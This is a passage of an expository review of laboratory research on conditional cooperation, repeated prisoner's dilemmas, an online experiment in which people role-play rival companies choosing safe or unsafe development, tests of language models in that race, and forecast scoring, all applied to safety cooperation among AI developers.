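In the standard public goods game, four people each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so it is worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the person who gave it. Each player ends up with 32 tokens if all four give everything and 20 if nobody gives anything. A player who gives nothing while the other three give everything gets 44, and a player who gives everything while the others give nothing gets 8. As in a prisoner's dilemma, someone who cares only about their own earnings gives nothing, whatever they expect from the others.

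Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, had people play this game using a version of the strategy method, in which players state in advance what they would do in each possible situation. Each player first chose a contribution without knowing what the others would give. Each then filled in a table showing how much they would give for every whole-number average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20.

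A four-sided die picked one member of each group to contribute according to their table, while the other three gave their ordinary contributions. In the paper's example, the three give 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6. The fourth player wrote 5 in the row for 6, so that player gives 5 and the project receives 23 tokens. Since any row might decide their earnings, players had a reason to fill in all of them honestly. The game ran only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation for cooperating.

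The players were 44 students at the University of Zurich, none studying economics, who earned about $21 on average. Half were conditional cooperators. Another 13, about 30%, were free riders who wrote zero in every row. Six students roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less and less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

Only four students matched the others exactly. Among the conditional cooperators, 12% of the entries were higher than what the others gave, and most of the entries that did not match were lower. The paper called this conditional cooperation "with a self-serving bias".

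Ordinary altruism does not explain these tables. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out that people who simply enjoy giving, or who want the group to earn as much as possible, should give the same amount in this game whatever the others do. Half of the students instead varied what they gave, so a forecast of their contributions needs to include what they expect from others.

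### Why cooperation decays

When people play the public goods game repeatedly, they usually contribute a fair amount at first and then less and less. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, investigated why contributions fall even though most players are willing to cooperate.

They had 140 students in Zurich fill in the same kind of table and also play ten rounds of the ordinary game, with the groups reshuffled after each round. In every round the students said how much they expected the others to give, and earned a small bonus for accuracy. Some sessions began with the tables and others with the ten rounds, but the order had no detectable effect on how students filled in the tables. This time 55% of the students were conditional cooperators and 23% were free riders.

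Contributions started at about 8 tokens and fell in all six sessions, and expectations fell with them. To test whether growing pessimism about each other caused the decline, Fischbacher and Gächter estimated how the students formed their expectations. A student's new expectation was about 0.57 times the old one, plus 0.42 times what the others had given in the last round, plus 0.1. The two weights add up to almost 1, so if everyone had given what they expected the others to give, contributions would have stayed near 8 tokens. Pessimism therefore resulted from the decline and did not cause it.

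Contributions fell because students gave less than they expected others to give. On average, their tables called for about 1 token plus 0.425 times the others' contribution. In the ten rounds they were more generous than that, and gave an amount somewhere between what their table called for and what they expected from the others. Putting the average table into the paper's fitted equation gives a simple rule, which is to contribute about 0.77 times what you expect from the others, less a quarter of a token. Suppose four identical players follow this rule and begin by expecting 10 tokens from each other:

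| Round | Tokens each player expects from the others | Tokens each player gives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 8.9 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

In round one each player expects the others to give 10 and gives 7.4. Each then sees that the others also gave 7.4, lowers their expectation part of the way, to 8.9, and gives about three-quarters of that. This continues until players give very little, even though no one in the group is a free rider. Fischbacher and Gächter found the same in their simulations. Replacing the varied students with identical average ones hardly changed the decline until the last few rounds, when the real students kept reducing their contributions and those of the identical students levelled off.

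A high share of conditional cooperators doesn't guarantee lasting cooperation, because the result also depends on how fully they match one another's contributions. Players can stop the decline in cooperation if they have a way to discipline each other. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that people punished free riders heavily even when punishing cost them money and brought no material benefit, and punished more the further someone fell below the group's standard.

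### Do the tables measure something real?

Researchers have since repeated the table experiment in Russia and on three continents and keep finding a mixture of conditional cooperators and free riders, though the exact shares are less certain. In the 2026 experiment in Bonn described below, 73% of the comparison group were conditional cooperators, far more than in Zurich. The definition may explain part of the gap, since the Bonn researchers counted anyone whose contributions rose significantly with the others' as a conditional cooperator and had no separate category for people who stop matching at high levels.

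There is evidence against confusion as a general explanation for rising tables. The common objection is that some players may not see that giving nothing pays best, and so write down a rising table because matching the others looks natural. But in both Zurich experiments, every participant had to answer ten questions about the payoffs correctly before playing. Fischbacher and Gächter also cite a 1988 study by James Andreoni in which players who had cut their contributions raised them again when the game restarted. They would have had no reason to do that if they had cut them because they had finally worked out the selfish strategy.

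Confusion does affect the results, though. Fischbacher and Gächter could not classify 10% of their students and treated them as confused. When they left those students out, the weight of the tables in explaining later contributions rose from 0.24 to 0.44, where 1 would mean the tables predicted contributions perfectly. *Facing the Grim Truth*, in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against robots, linked players' mistakes to differences in cognitive ability. It also found a persistent bias towards cooperation in some players, which kindness can't easily explain because their opponents were robots.

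The tables predict later behaviour moderately well. Students whose tables rose more steeply also responded more strongly to their expectations in the ten rounds (a correlation of 0.39), and average generosity in the two parts had a correlation of 0.40. These correlations show that the tables measure something lasting, but leave most of the differences between people unexplained. Expectations mattered more in the first five rounds and the tables in the last five, so early behaviour was a poor guide to how much students would give after their initial optimism faded.

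### Playing the same opponent again

The Zurich students had new partners in every round, so a repeated prisoner's dilemma between fixed partners is closer to the developers' situation. Experimenters usually make the length of the game uncertain by having a computer decide after each round, with a known probability, whether it continues.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, combined the data from 15 such papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. Two-thirds of the choices came from their own experiments, but they report that the main results also hold in other researchers' data. They estimated how often people would cooperate in the first round under the payoffs of a 1978 experiment by Roth and Murnighan. These payoffs are the same, apart from scale, as those in the earlier example of copiers and always-cutters, so the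 same formula gives the belief thresholds.

| Probability of continuing | Belief threshold | Cooperation in first game | In seventh game | In fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | None, since cooperating never pays | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 6% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

By their fifteenth game, people's behavior roughly matches the thresholds. They mostly defect where no belief could justify cooperating, mostly cooperate where a little trust is enough, and split evenly where cooperating requires believing that the opponent is as likely as not to reciprocate. In their first game, they behave almost the same way in all three situations. Roth and Murnighan's participants, who played a single repeated game against a programmed opponent, responded only weakly to the probability that the game would continue.

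An earlier paper, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* by Dal Bó and Fréchette, found that cooperation fell to low levels as players gained experience when the payoffs and horizon could not support it in equilibrium. The survey adds that payoffs that can support cooperation don't ensure it. Dal Bó and Fréchette concluded that cooperation becomes common only when the belief threshold is low, so that cooperating is worthwhile even for someone quite unsure whether the other player will cooperate.

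### Beliefs during play

Those experiments recorded only what people did, so researchers had to infer what they believed. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2024) measured beliefs directly. Its 302 participants played prisoner's dilemmas that either lasted exactly eight rounds or continued after each round with probability 7/8, which also gives eight rounds on average. After making each choice, and before seeing the opponent's, players estimated the probability that the opponent had cooperated. They could win money for accurate estimates. The experimenters introduced this question only after four games, so that it wouldn't affect how people first played.

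Averaged over all rounds, the forecasts differed from actual cooperation by less than one percentage point in the fixed-length games and by about two points in the open-ended ones. Errors were larger in particular rounds. In the open-ended games, players underestimated first-round cooperation by 11 points. In the fixed-length games, they overestimated cooperation in round seven by 9.5 points, because they expected it to break down near the end but more slowly than it did.

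After seven rounds of unbroken cooperation, players put the chance that their opponents would cooperate in round eight above 95% if the game was open-ended, but below 60% if they knew that round eight was the last. A developer that believes the race is about to be decided would have a similar reason to discount a rival's good record.

Forecasts were much less accurate after a betrayal. Aoyagi and colleagues checked whether each player had correctly judged cooperation to be unlikely, uncertain or likely, based on how often people in the same situation cooperated. In the first round of the open-ended games, 67% of forecasts passed this test. When a player had cooperated in the first round and the opponent had not, only 29% of the player's forecasts for the second round passed. The test compares a forecast with the behaviour of a group, so it doesn't show whether players could tell which opponents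 would cooperate.

In the open-ended games, 94% of players who thought the other player would probably cooperate in the first round cooperated themselves, compared with 39% of those who thought the other player probably wouldn't. Players' beliefs about others' strategies also varied with their own strategy. About 9% of players always defected, and Aoyagi and colleagues estimated that these players expected everybody else to do so too. This estimate comes from only about 14 people, so the exact figure is unreliable. Players with other strategies also tended to overestimate how many people shared their strategy, although those who used the most common strategies did so much less or not at all.

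Such differences can persist through a lot of experience because players rarely reach the situations that would settle them. Two players who cooperate from the start never find out whether the other would have retaliated against a defection or forgiven it. Similarly, developers that have all been careful so far have little evidence about how their rivals would respond if one of them stopped.

Gill and Rosokha (2024), in *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked players what strategies they thought others were using. Their answers strongly predicted cooperation and became more accurate with experience.

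### When others may be using AI

These experiments show that beliefs and cooperation are correlated, but people inclined to cooperate may also be inclined to expect cooperation from others. A better test changes something about the other players and keeps a person's own situation the same. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, ran such a test online in April 2026 with volunteers from the University of Bonn's pool.

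The main comparison was between two groups of about 80 people, none of whom were allowed to use AI. The experimenters told one group that the people they would play with weren't allowed to use AI either, and told the other that some of the people they would play with might use it to make their decisions. Both groups then played the public goods game with the Zurich payoffs.

People who knew that others might use AI gave 7.4 tokens on average, compared with 9.5 in the other group, a fall of 22%. (The paper reports 29% because it divides the gap by the lower number.) The difference was narrowly significant at the 5% level (*p* = 0.042). Conditional cooperators made up 80% of participants when others might use AI and 73% when they could not, a difference that could be due to chance, and free riders made up 12% or 13% in both groups. So contributions fell although the mix of types stayed about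 the same.

The results only partly support the explanation that people gave less because they expected others to give less. Expected contributions fell from 7.8 to 7.3 tokens, which could easily be due to chance. Beliefs about norms clearly fell, with the contribution people thought others would consider appropriate dropping from 8.6 to 6.6 tokens. Conditional cooperators also matched others' contributions a little less closely when AI use was possible, so their preferences changed slightly too.

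The evidence that expectations changed is clearer in a second game. Each player divides 20 hours between a private project and a joint project, which pays according to the smallest contribution in the group. Each player earns 32 if everyone puts all 20 hours into the joint project, but a player who does so earns nothing if anyone else contributes no hours. This is an assurance game, and a player choosing between contributing all 20 hours and none should contribute all 20 only if they are at least 62.5% sure that all three others will too.

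Atella-Suri and Kube predicted that possible AI use would raise effort in this game, because they thought AI advice would help people see that everyone earns the most when all players give full effort. Instead, effort fell from 12.6 to 10.4 hours. The effort players expected from others also fell, from 11.4 to 9.4 hours, but players in the two groups responded almost identically to any given level of effort by others.

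Players had some reason to be unsure what AI would recommend. The researchers asked two chatbots for advice on the public goods game, 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant advised giving nothing in 95 runs, while Gemini 3 Fast advised giving nothing in 43 and everything in 54.

Each game ran only once, so players could not learn whether their suspicion of the others was justified. The experimenters measured beliefs after telling participants about the AI rule, but did not vary the beliefs themselves. Participants also felt less close to people who might use AI, which may have reduced contributions apart from any effect of their beliefs.

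### From students to frontier developers

The mechanism by which cooperation decays is probably the finding that applies best to developers, because it doesn't depend on anything peculiar to students. If each member of a group does somewhat less than it expects the others to do, and then adjusts its expectations to what it sees, the whole group will do less over time. Because safety spending is so loosely defined, a company can sincerely believe it is keeping up with rivals while doing less. Secrecy might slow the decline, because companies that can't see each other's spending have little to adjust to, but it also hides the shortfall.

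The proportions of types are less useful. No experiment described here measured how many firms are conditional cooperators, and a small group can differ greatly from the average. If five developers were like five students drawn at random from the 140 in Zurich, there would be about a 73% chance that at least one was a free rider. If one reckless company can spoil a safety effort, that chance matters more than the 55% of students who were conditional cooperators.

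Larger stakes could make developers either more or less cooperative than the players in these experiments. The players earned tens of dollars, while a company that gives up a lead may lose billions. But cutting safety may also risk disaster, whereas giving nothing in a public goods game does not. Fernández Domingos and Han included such a risk in their AI race experiment.

Repeated contact should help developers cooperate, as it does in the formal models, but laboratory players learned to take advantage of repetition by playing many complete games, and the developers are in their first. Most of the repeated games also had only two players, so someone who stopped cooperating punished only the opponent. If a developer with four rivals responds to one careless company by racing, it also puts pressure on the three careful ones.

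A student filling in a table consults only their own preferences, but a company's safety behaviour comes out of disagreements among executives, investors, board members and staff, and it can change when a chief executive leaves. A company's type may therefore be less stable than a person's. But a company also writes policies and answers to people who can object when it breaks them, which might make it more predictable than students playing anonymously.

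The experimenters also kept most of these players from talking to one another. Fischbacher and Gächter list communication, punishment, rewards and well-designed institutions among the things that can sustain cooperation. Developers can make public promises, and they hire each other's staff, so they know far more about one another than the students did. But competition law makes it risky for them to agree privately on how fast to develop AI, and that is the kind of conversation most likely to help.

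## An experiment with people playing rival AI developers

Fernández Domingos and Han built a game that, unlike the public goods game, has a finish line and lets players pull ahead of each other. They paired strangers online as rival companies in a technology race, and each player repeatedly chose between careful development and faster, riskier development. The players could see each other's past moves, so the experiment shows how people respond when a rival cuts safety, but much less about what they expected the rival to do.

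### The rules of the race

The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a platform for paid studies. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus that depended on play. Participants had five attempts to pass a test on the rules. Some failed it, many more ran out of time at some point, and 340 finished. Of the people in the main analysis, 44% were South African and the average age was 28.

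The software matched each participant with an anonymous competitor, and each acted for one of two companies competing for "technological supremacy". The instructions never mentioned AI, so participants' views about AI risk probably had little influence on how they played.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player one step along the track and Unsafe moved them a step and a half. Each player also earned points for the round:

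| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. The prize was far larger than anything a player could expect to earn from the rounds.

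Players faced no penalty for Unsafe moves until the race ended. Those who won or tied then risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race, including the prize. The chance of a setback was the share of their moves that had been Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 90% cap, a winner who had played Unsafe in five of nine rounds had a 50% chance of losing everything. Players who lost the race kept their small earnings no matter how often they had played Unsafe.

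The instructions said the race would last ten rounds on average, but the rule gives an average of nine because the race can end straight after the fifth round. Fernández Domingos and Han noticed the mistake only when they analysed the data. The 173 races averaged 9.56 rounds, and using ten rounds instead of nine hardly changes any of the calculations below.

### Two predictions that failed

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two hypotheses. They expected people to play Safe more often with a 90% cap than with a 60% cap, and they expected people's general appetite for risk to predict how often they played Unsafe.

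The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time on average with either cap. Before the race, the researchers had measured appetite for risk by asking each participant to pick one of six gambles, which ranged from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. People who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to play Unsafe. *Humans Are More Diverse* reanalysed the public data and found almost no correlation (−0.015) between appetite for risk and playing Unsafe.

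The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first participants behaved. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The eight-point gap is narrowly significant in a simple comparison, but not in a regression that accounts for nationality, age, sex, appetite for risk and the influence paired players have on each other. One caption in the paper reverses the direction of the gap, but the averages are clear.

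The groups also differed in ways the researchers did not control. They ran the groups one after another between June 2024 and July 2025, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how people respond to the level of risk.

### What went with unsafe moves

The findings behind the paper's title came from an exploratory analysis, in which Fernández Domingos and Han looked for patterns they had not predicted. They used 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards to estimate how the state of the race related to a player's next choice.

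The rival's last move was the most reliable predictor of a player's next move. In the fullest version of the analysis, for players who had just played Safe, a rival's Unsafe move had a coefficient of 0.607, which multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 1.8. If one of these players would choose Unsafe half the time after a Safe move by the rival, they would choose it about 65% of the time after an Unsafe one. For players who had just played Unsafe, the estimates imply a larger factor of about 2.7.

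A second analysis, preregistered to test appetite for risk, found a smaller effect. A rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of Unsafe play by only 1.3, which narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.057). This analysis allowed each pair to have its own general level of Unsafe play, so some of the apparent reaction to a rival's last move may be a habit the pair had already settled into.

The evidence that falling behind makes players choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, trailing by one more step multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.3. This effect was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant in the analysis that left out players' first-round choices. The same estimates imply that position had almost no effect when only the rival had just played Unsafe, and that players who had just played Unsafe themselves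 were slightly more likely to do so again if they were ahead.

People who opened with an Unsafe move were also somewhat more likely to play Unsafe later. In the fullest analysis, their odds of doing so were about 1.2 times those of other players, though the difference was significant only at the 10% level. An opening move may reflect a person's temperament or plan, but the estimate is too uncertain for a rival to rely on.

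These patterns are averages and predict individual players poorly. *Humans Are More Diverse* trained a classifier to predict each person's next choice from both players' last moves, the gap between them, the risk cap and the round number. The classifier ranked a random Unsafe decision above a random Safe one 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy, averaged over Safe and Unsafe decisions, was 54%. The players could see the same information, so a player using it to forecast a rival's next move would have done little better than chance.

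### The beliefs that would justify playing Safe

The experiment's payoffs are known exactly, so we can calculate how much trust in a rival would have made safety worthwhile. Suppose each player plays either Safe in every round or Unsafe in every round. Over the expected nine rounds, two Safe players tie and each earn 50 points from the prize and 9 from the rounds, for a total of 59. Two Unsafe players also tie and would earn 68 each, but they face the full setback risk, which is capped at 60%, so each earns an average of 40% of 68, or 27.2.

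| Player's plan | Rival always plays Safe | Rival always plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59.0 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe, 10% cap | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| Always Unsafe, 60% cap | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| Always Unsafe, 90% cap | 12.2 | 6.8 |

With a 10% cap, a player earns more by always playing Unsafe, whatever the rival does. Two Unsafe players also each earn slightly more than two Safe players, so the race is not a prisoner's dilemma. Fernández Domingos and Han calculated that two Safe players earn more than two Unsafe players only if the cap is above about 13%.

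With a 60% cap, the race becomes an assurance game. Playing Safe earns 10.4 points more than playing Unsafe against a Safe rival, and 21.8 points less against an Unsafe one. Safe therefore has the higher expected score only if the player thinks the rival is more than about 68% likely to play Safe. With a 90% cap, the possible gain is 46.8 points and the possible loss is 1.4, so a 3% chance that the rival will play Safe is enough.

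| Risk cap | Belief needed to play Safe | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | No belief is high enough | 64% |
| 60% | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 3% | 56% |

Players did not behave as these thresholds suggest. They chose Safe about 44% of the time with both the 60% cap and the 90% cap. A participant who took 44% as the probability of meeting a Safe rival should have played Unsafe with the 60% cap and Safe with the 90% cap. With a 10% cap, more than a third of choices were Safe, although no belief about the rival could have made that profitable.

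Part of the mismatch comes from limiting players to two plans. With a 90% cap, someone who is certain that the rival will always play Safe should not always play Safe too. In a nine-round race, one Unsafe move would put them half a step ahead and win them the whole prize, with only a 10% risk of a setback, so they would expect about 99 points instead of 59. Some Unsafe play is therefore sensible even with a 90% cap, but it should be rare, whereas the players chose Unsafe more than half the time.

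The small stakes may also have mattered. In the 90% group, a player could expect to gain at most about 94p by trusting a Safe rival, so someone who found the odds hard to work out had little reason to try. The higher payoff for Unsafe was visible in every round.

### A model with four strategies

Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model to explain their results. Each simulated player follows one of four strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe ignore the rival. Conditionally Safe opens with Safe and then copies the rival's last move, and Conditionally Antisocial Safe opens with Unsafe and then does the same. The researchers included the last strategy, which earlier models of AI races usually left out, because many participants had opened with Unsafe and then responded to their rival.

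Copying a rival's moves reduces the trust a player needs to play Safe. A Conditionally Safe player who meets an Always Unsafe rival plays Safe once and Unsafe from then on. The player stays half a step behind and loses the race, so never faces a setback. This earns 16.6 points over nine rounds, compared with 5.4 for Always Safe. If the rival is either Conditionally Safe or Always Unsafe, the belief threshold with a 60% cap falls from 68% to about 48%. With a 90% cap, Conditionally Safe earns more than Always Unsafe against either rival, so it requires no trust.

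With a 60% cap, however, a Conditionally Safe player can be exploited by a rival who opens with Unsafe and then copies the other player's previous move. The two players then take turns playing Unsafe, and the rival is half a step ahead if the race ends after an odd number of rounds. Under the paper's rules, this strategy earns about 62 points on average, slightly more than the 59 from mutual safety. Fernández Domingos and Han found that with a 10% or 60% cap, the only equilibrium is Always Unsafe or the similar strategy of opening with Unsafe and then copying. With a 90% cap, the only equilibrium is for both players to be Conditionally Safe. Always Safe is never an equilibrium, because a rival can beat it with one early Unsafe move.

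In the evolutionary version, 100 players imitate strategies that earn more and occasionally switch at random. A parameter sets how strongly they respond to differences in earnings. When it is 2, a player who compares strategies has an 88% chance of adopting one that earns a single point more. When it is 0.01, the player has only a 62% chance of adopting one that earns 50 points more.

*Humans Are More Diverse* reports that, with the strong response, the model predicts that 99% of choices will be Unsafe with a 10% cap, 98% with a 60% cap and 2% with a 90% cap. Real players' choices were far from these predictions. The model comes closest to the data when the parameter is 0.01 and players switch strategies at random 5% of the time, so earnings barely influence the modelled players. Fernández Domingos and Han interpret this as noise in human behaviour and say that the model captures the pattern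 across the three groups. But the fit is weak evidence that people were using these four strategies, because there are only three groups to match and the researchers chose the strategies after seeing the data.

### What the experiment leaves open

A player's response to a rival's last move does not show what the player expects the rival to do next. A player might follow an Unsafe move with another because they now expect more Unsafe moves, because they want to punish the rival or catch up, or because the move made recklessness seem acceptable. A frontier developer would need to know which reason applies, since better information about a rival could change a mistaken expectation but would not satisfy a wish to punish.

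The researchers asked about expectations only once, in an open question after the race: "Did you expect your competitor to choose SAFE/UNSAFE more often? Why?" Participants already knew what their competitor had done, which could have affected their memory of what they had expected. The paper does not analyse the answers, and the public data omit them to protect participants' privacy.

The researchers did not control the rival's moves either, so the experiment cannot show that one Unsafe move caused the next. If a computer had played the rival and chosen its moves at random, those moves would have caused any difference in the responses.

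The setback in this race harmed only the player who suffered it. A disaster caused by one AI developer could also harm its rivals and everyone else, so developers have a reason to care about each other's safety that the participants lacked. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) presents an earlier theoretical model in which developers that skip safety may be found out and then earn nothing from their products in that round. The experiment had no customers or regulators who could impose such a penalty.

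### Other races in the laboratory

Economists ran experiments on patent races long before the current competition in AI. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) tested a theory of how firms should invest as they move towards a discovery. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were only a little behind, and the gap between competitors mostly did not affect investment in the way the theory predicted. Tied players invested more near the end, but investment generally rose with progress, so the close contest may not have been the reason.

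In the game in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), two players competed for a prize that went to the first to reach a target amount of knowledge. Each round, they chose to do no research, a little or a lot, with more research costing more. If both invested in the same round, each also learned something from the other. Kassab and Xie found that players who were behind invested the least, players who were ahead invested more, and players who were level invested the most.

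This seems to contradict the idea that falling behind makes people race harder, but the games differ in what it costs to catch up. In Kassab and Xie's game, a follower must pay for research that will probably be wasted, so giving up can be the best choice. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, Unsafe earns more in every round and a losing player never faces a setback, so a follower has no financial reason to slow down. Whether a trailing AI developer would cut safety or drop out probably depends on which game its situation resembles. If cutting safety saves money as well as time, Fernández Domingos and Han's race is the better guide. If staying near the frontier requires ever larger spending on computing power, some followers may give up.

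Kassab and Xie also describe an experiment by Silipo (2005) in which players could do their research jointly. Players were more likely to cooperate if they started level, and they stopped cooperating as the finish approached. The players in Aoyagi and colleagues' repeated games also expected cooperation to fail in a known last round.

Professionals have mostly faced these questions in role-playing exercises, where nobody's pay depends on the result. In Intelligence Rising, a game that academics have run since 2019, players act as government leaders and company executives during the development of advanced AI. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers reported that a race usually emerges between the technology firms, which stress safety to governments but often give it low priority internally. These are the organisers' observations of a game they designed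 around such a race, so they are more useful as illustrations than as measurements. No published experiment appears to have put staff from frontier AI developers through a race with measured choices and payoffs.

### Language models as developers

*Humans Are More Diverse* tested seven language models in Fernández Domingos and Han's race, with each model playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33%, and Google's three Gemini models between 73% and 83%. The human average was 56%.

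Claude Opus 5 came closest to the belief thresholds. It played Unsafe in almost every low-risk round and almost never when the risk was high. But a rule based only on the risk cap would produce the same choices, so the model may not have formed a belief about its opponent.

Only GPT-5.4-nano, another small OpenAI model, came close to the human average, choosing Unsafe 54% of the time. No model matched the variety of human play. The researchers grouped similar sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, and people used all eleven. GPT-5-nano's play fell into three mostly Safe patterns 95% of the time. Simulating a rival with a single model would therefore produce far less variety than real people show.

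The models' choices also depended heavily on wording. Telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised its rate of Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison did not take this test, so it is unclear how well they followed the race.

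### Asking players for forecasts

The main findings of these race experiments don't include players' forecasts of a rival's next move, but researchers have collected such forecasts in simpler games. Akata and colleagues (2025), discussed in *Humans Are More Diverse*, found that language models in repeated games sometimes predicted an opponent's pattern without acting on the prediction. Asking a model for its prediction before it moved improved coordination and the model's score.

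One informal test asked people for probabilities about an AI race, though it concerned governments and involved no game. For the post *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 members of a Telegram channel estimated the chances of four cooperative actions between the United States and China. About half first considered an imagined crisis in which China had made an AI breakthrough. The author thought the scenario might have raised the estimates, but 42 volunteers from one online community are too small and unusual a group to show whether it did.

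Researchers could easily add forecasts to the race experiment by having players state, before each move, the probability that their rival will choose Safe, with a bonus for accuracy, as in Aoyagi and colleagues' experiment. They could then check whether a rival's Unsafe move lowers that probability, and whether players who expect their rival to choose Safe are more likely to choose it too. If forecasts fell after an Unsafe move but players' choices did not follow their forecasts, something else would have to explain how players respond to rivals.

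## Predicting a group's rate and predicting each member

A forecaster could have correctly predicted the overall rate of Unsafe play in Fernández Domingos and Han's race but barely been able to predict any one player's next move. Forecasts of developers' safety behaviour can go wrong in the same way, so it helps to score forecasts about a group separately from forecasts about its members.

### Scoring a forecast

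A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecaster predicts. Of the developers that a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of investing in safety, about 70% do. Telling cases apart is a different skill, that of giving higher probabilities to the developers that will invest than to the ones that won't.

The Brier score depends on how well a forecaster predicts both the group's rate and each member's choice. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the developer invested, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

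Suppose six of ten developers invest in safety, and two forecasters predict what each will do:

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for five of the investors | 60% | 90% |
| Forecast for the sixth investor | 60% | 10% |
| Forecast for the four others | 60% | 10% |
| Rate the forecasts imply | 60% | 50% |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.09 |

A misses by 0.4 on the six investors and by 0.6 on the other four, so its mean squared error is (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36)/10 = 0.24. B misses by 0.1 on nine developers and by 0.9 on one, so its mean squared error is (9 × 0.01 + 0.81)/10 = 0.09. B predicts individual developers more accurately, even though A's estimate of the group's rate is better.

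B's score is lower than A's because B can tell the developers apart. Giving every developer the true rate, as A does, scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. All five developers that B rated at 90% invested, as did one of the five that B rated at 10%. Each group's investment rate is 0.4 away from the overall rate, which lowers B's score by 0.4², or 0.16. B's calibration is slightly off because both groups invested 10 points more often than B forecast, which adds 0.1², or 0.01. B's score is therefore 0.24 − 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.09.

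If a developer with a belief threshold of two-thirds relied on A's 60% forecast, it would race against all ten, including the six that would have been careful. If it relied on B's forecasts, it would correctly trust five and misjudge only one.

B's score is very unlikely to be luck, because someone who picked five of the ten names at random would have only a 2% chance of picking five investors. With fewer developers, a score like this could easily be luck. If three of four developers invest, someone who picks two names at random has a 50% chance of picking two investors.

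### When every rival has to comply

Suppose a safety effort works only if all five of a developer's rivals comply, and each independently has a 90% chance of complying. The chance that all five comply is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If each has a 60% chance, the chance that all five comply is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. A forecast that 60% of companies will comply therefore implies that the effort will very likely fail.

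The average can also hide the company that matters most. Suppose four rivals each have a 90% chance of complying and the fifth has a 10% chance, so the average is 74%. If the companies decide independently, the chance that all five comply is about 7%, but a developer that knows only the average and gives each rival 74% would estimate 22%. Even if the companies influence one another, the chance that all five comply can't exceed the chance that the least likely one does. Identifying a probable holdout is therefore more useful than refining the estimates for the other four.

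A common cause, such as a law or a shared scare, changes the calculation. Suppose there is an even chance that the government passes a safety law. If it does, each rival has a 95% chance of complying, and if it doesn't, each has a 25% chance. Each rival's overall chance is still 60%, so a forecaster should expect three of the five to comply on average.

| | Five independent rivals | Five rivals under the same possible law |
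|---|---|---|
| Chance that each complies | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that all comply | 8% | 39% |
| Chance that none complies | 1% | 12% |

Full compliance is about five times as likely with the possible law, because most of the uncertainty is about whether the law passes. The developer also learns more from watching any one rival. If the rivals are independent, seeing one comply doesn't change the estimate for the others. If they are waiting on the same law, one rival's compliance raises the estimate for each of the others from 60% to 80%, and one refusal lowers it to 29%. If the law passes, the chance that all five comply is 77%.

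A shared scare, such as a serious accident at one company, could work in much the same way. It is probably a less dependable common cause than a law, because companies can disagree about what the accident showed and the fear can fade.

### Can people tell who will cooperate?

People are fairly good at predicting how a group responds to incentives. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016), each participant played one of four versions of the game once. The versions differed only in the payoff for mutual cooperation. As that payoff rose, the cooperation rate rose from 23% to 60%, and participants' beliefs about the rate closely followed it.

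Predicting individuals is harder. In *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012) used a Dutch television game show that ended with two contestants each choosing whether to share or grab a prize. If both shared, they split it. If only one grabbed, that player took everything, and if both grabbed, neither got anything. The median prize was €1,683. The contestants talked face to face before choosing, so anyone who planned to grab had a good reason to lie.

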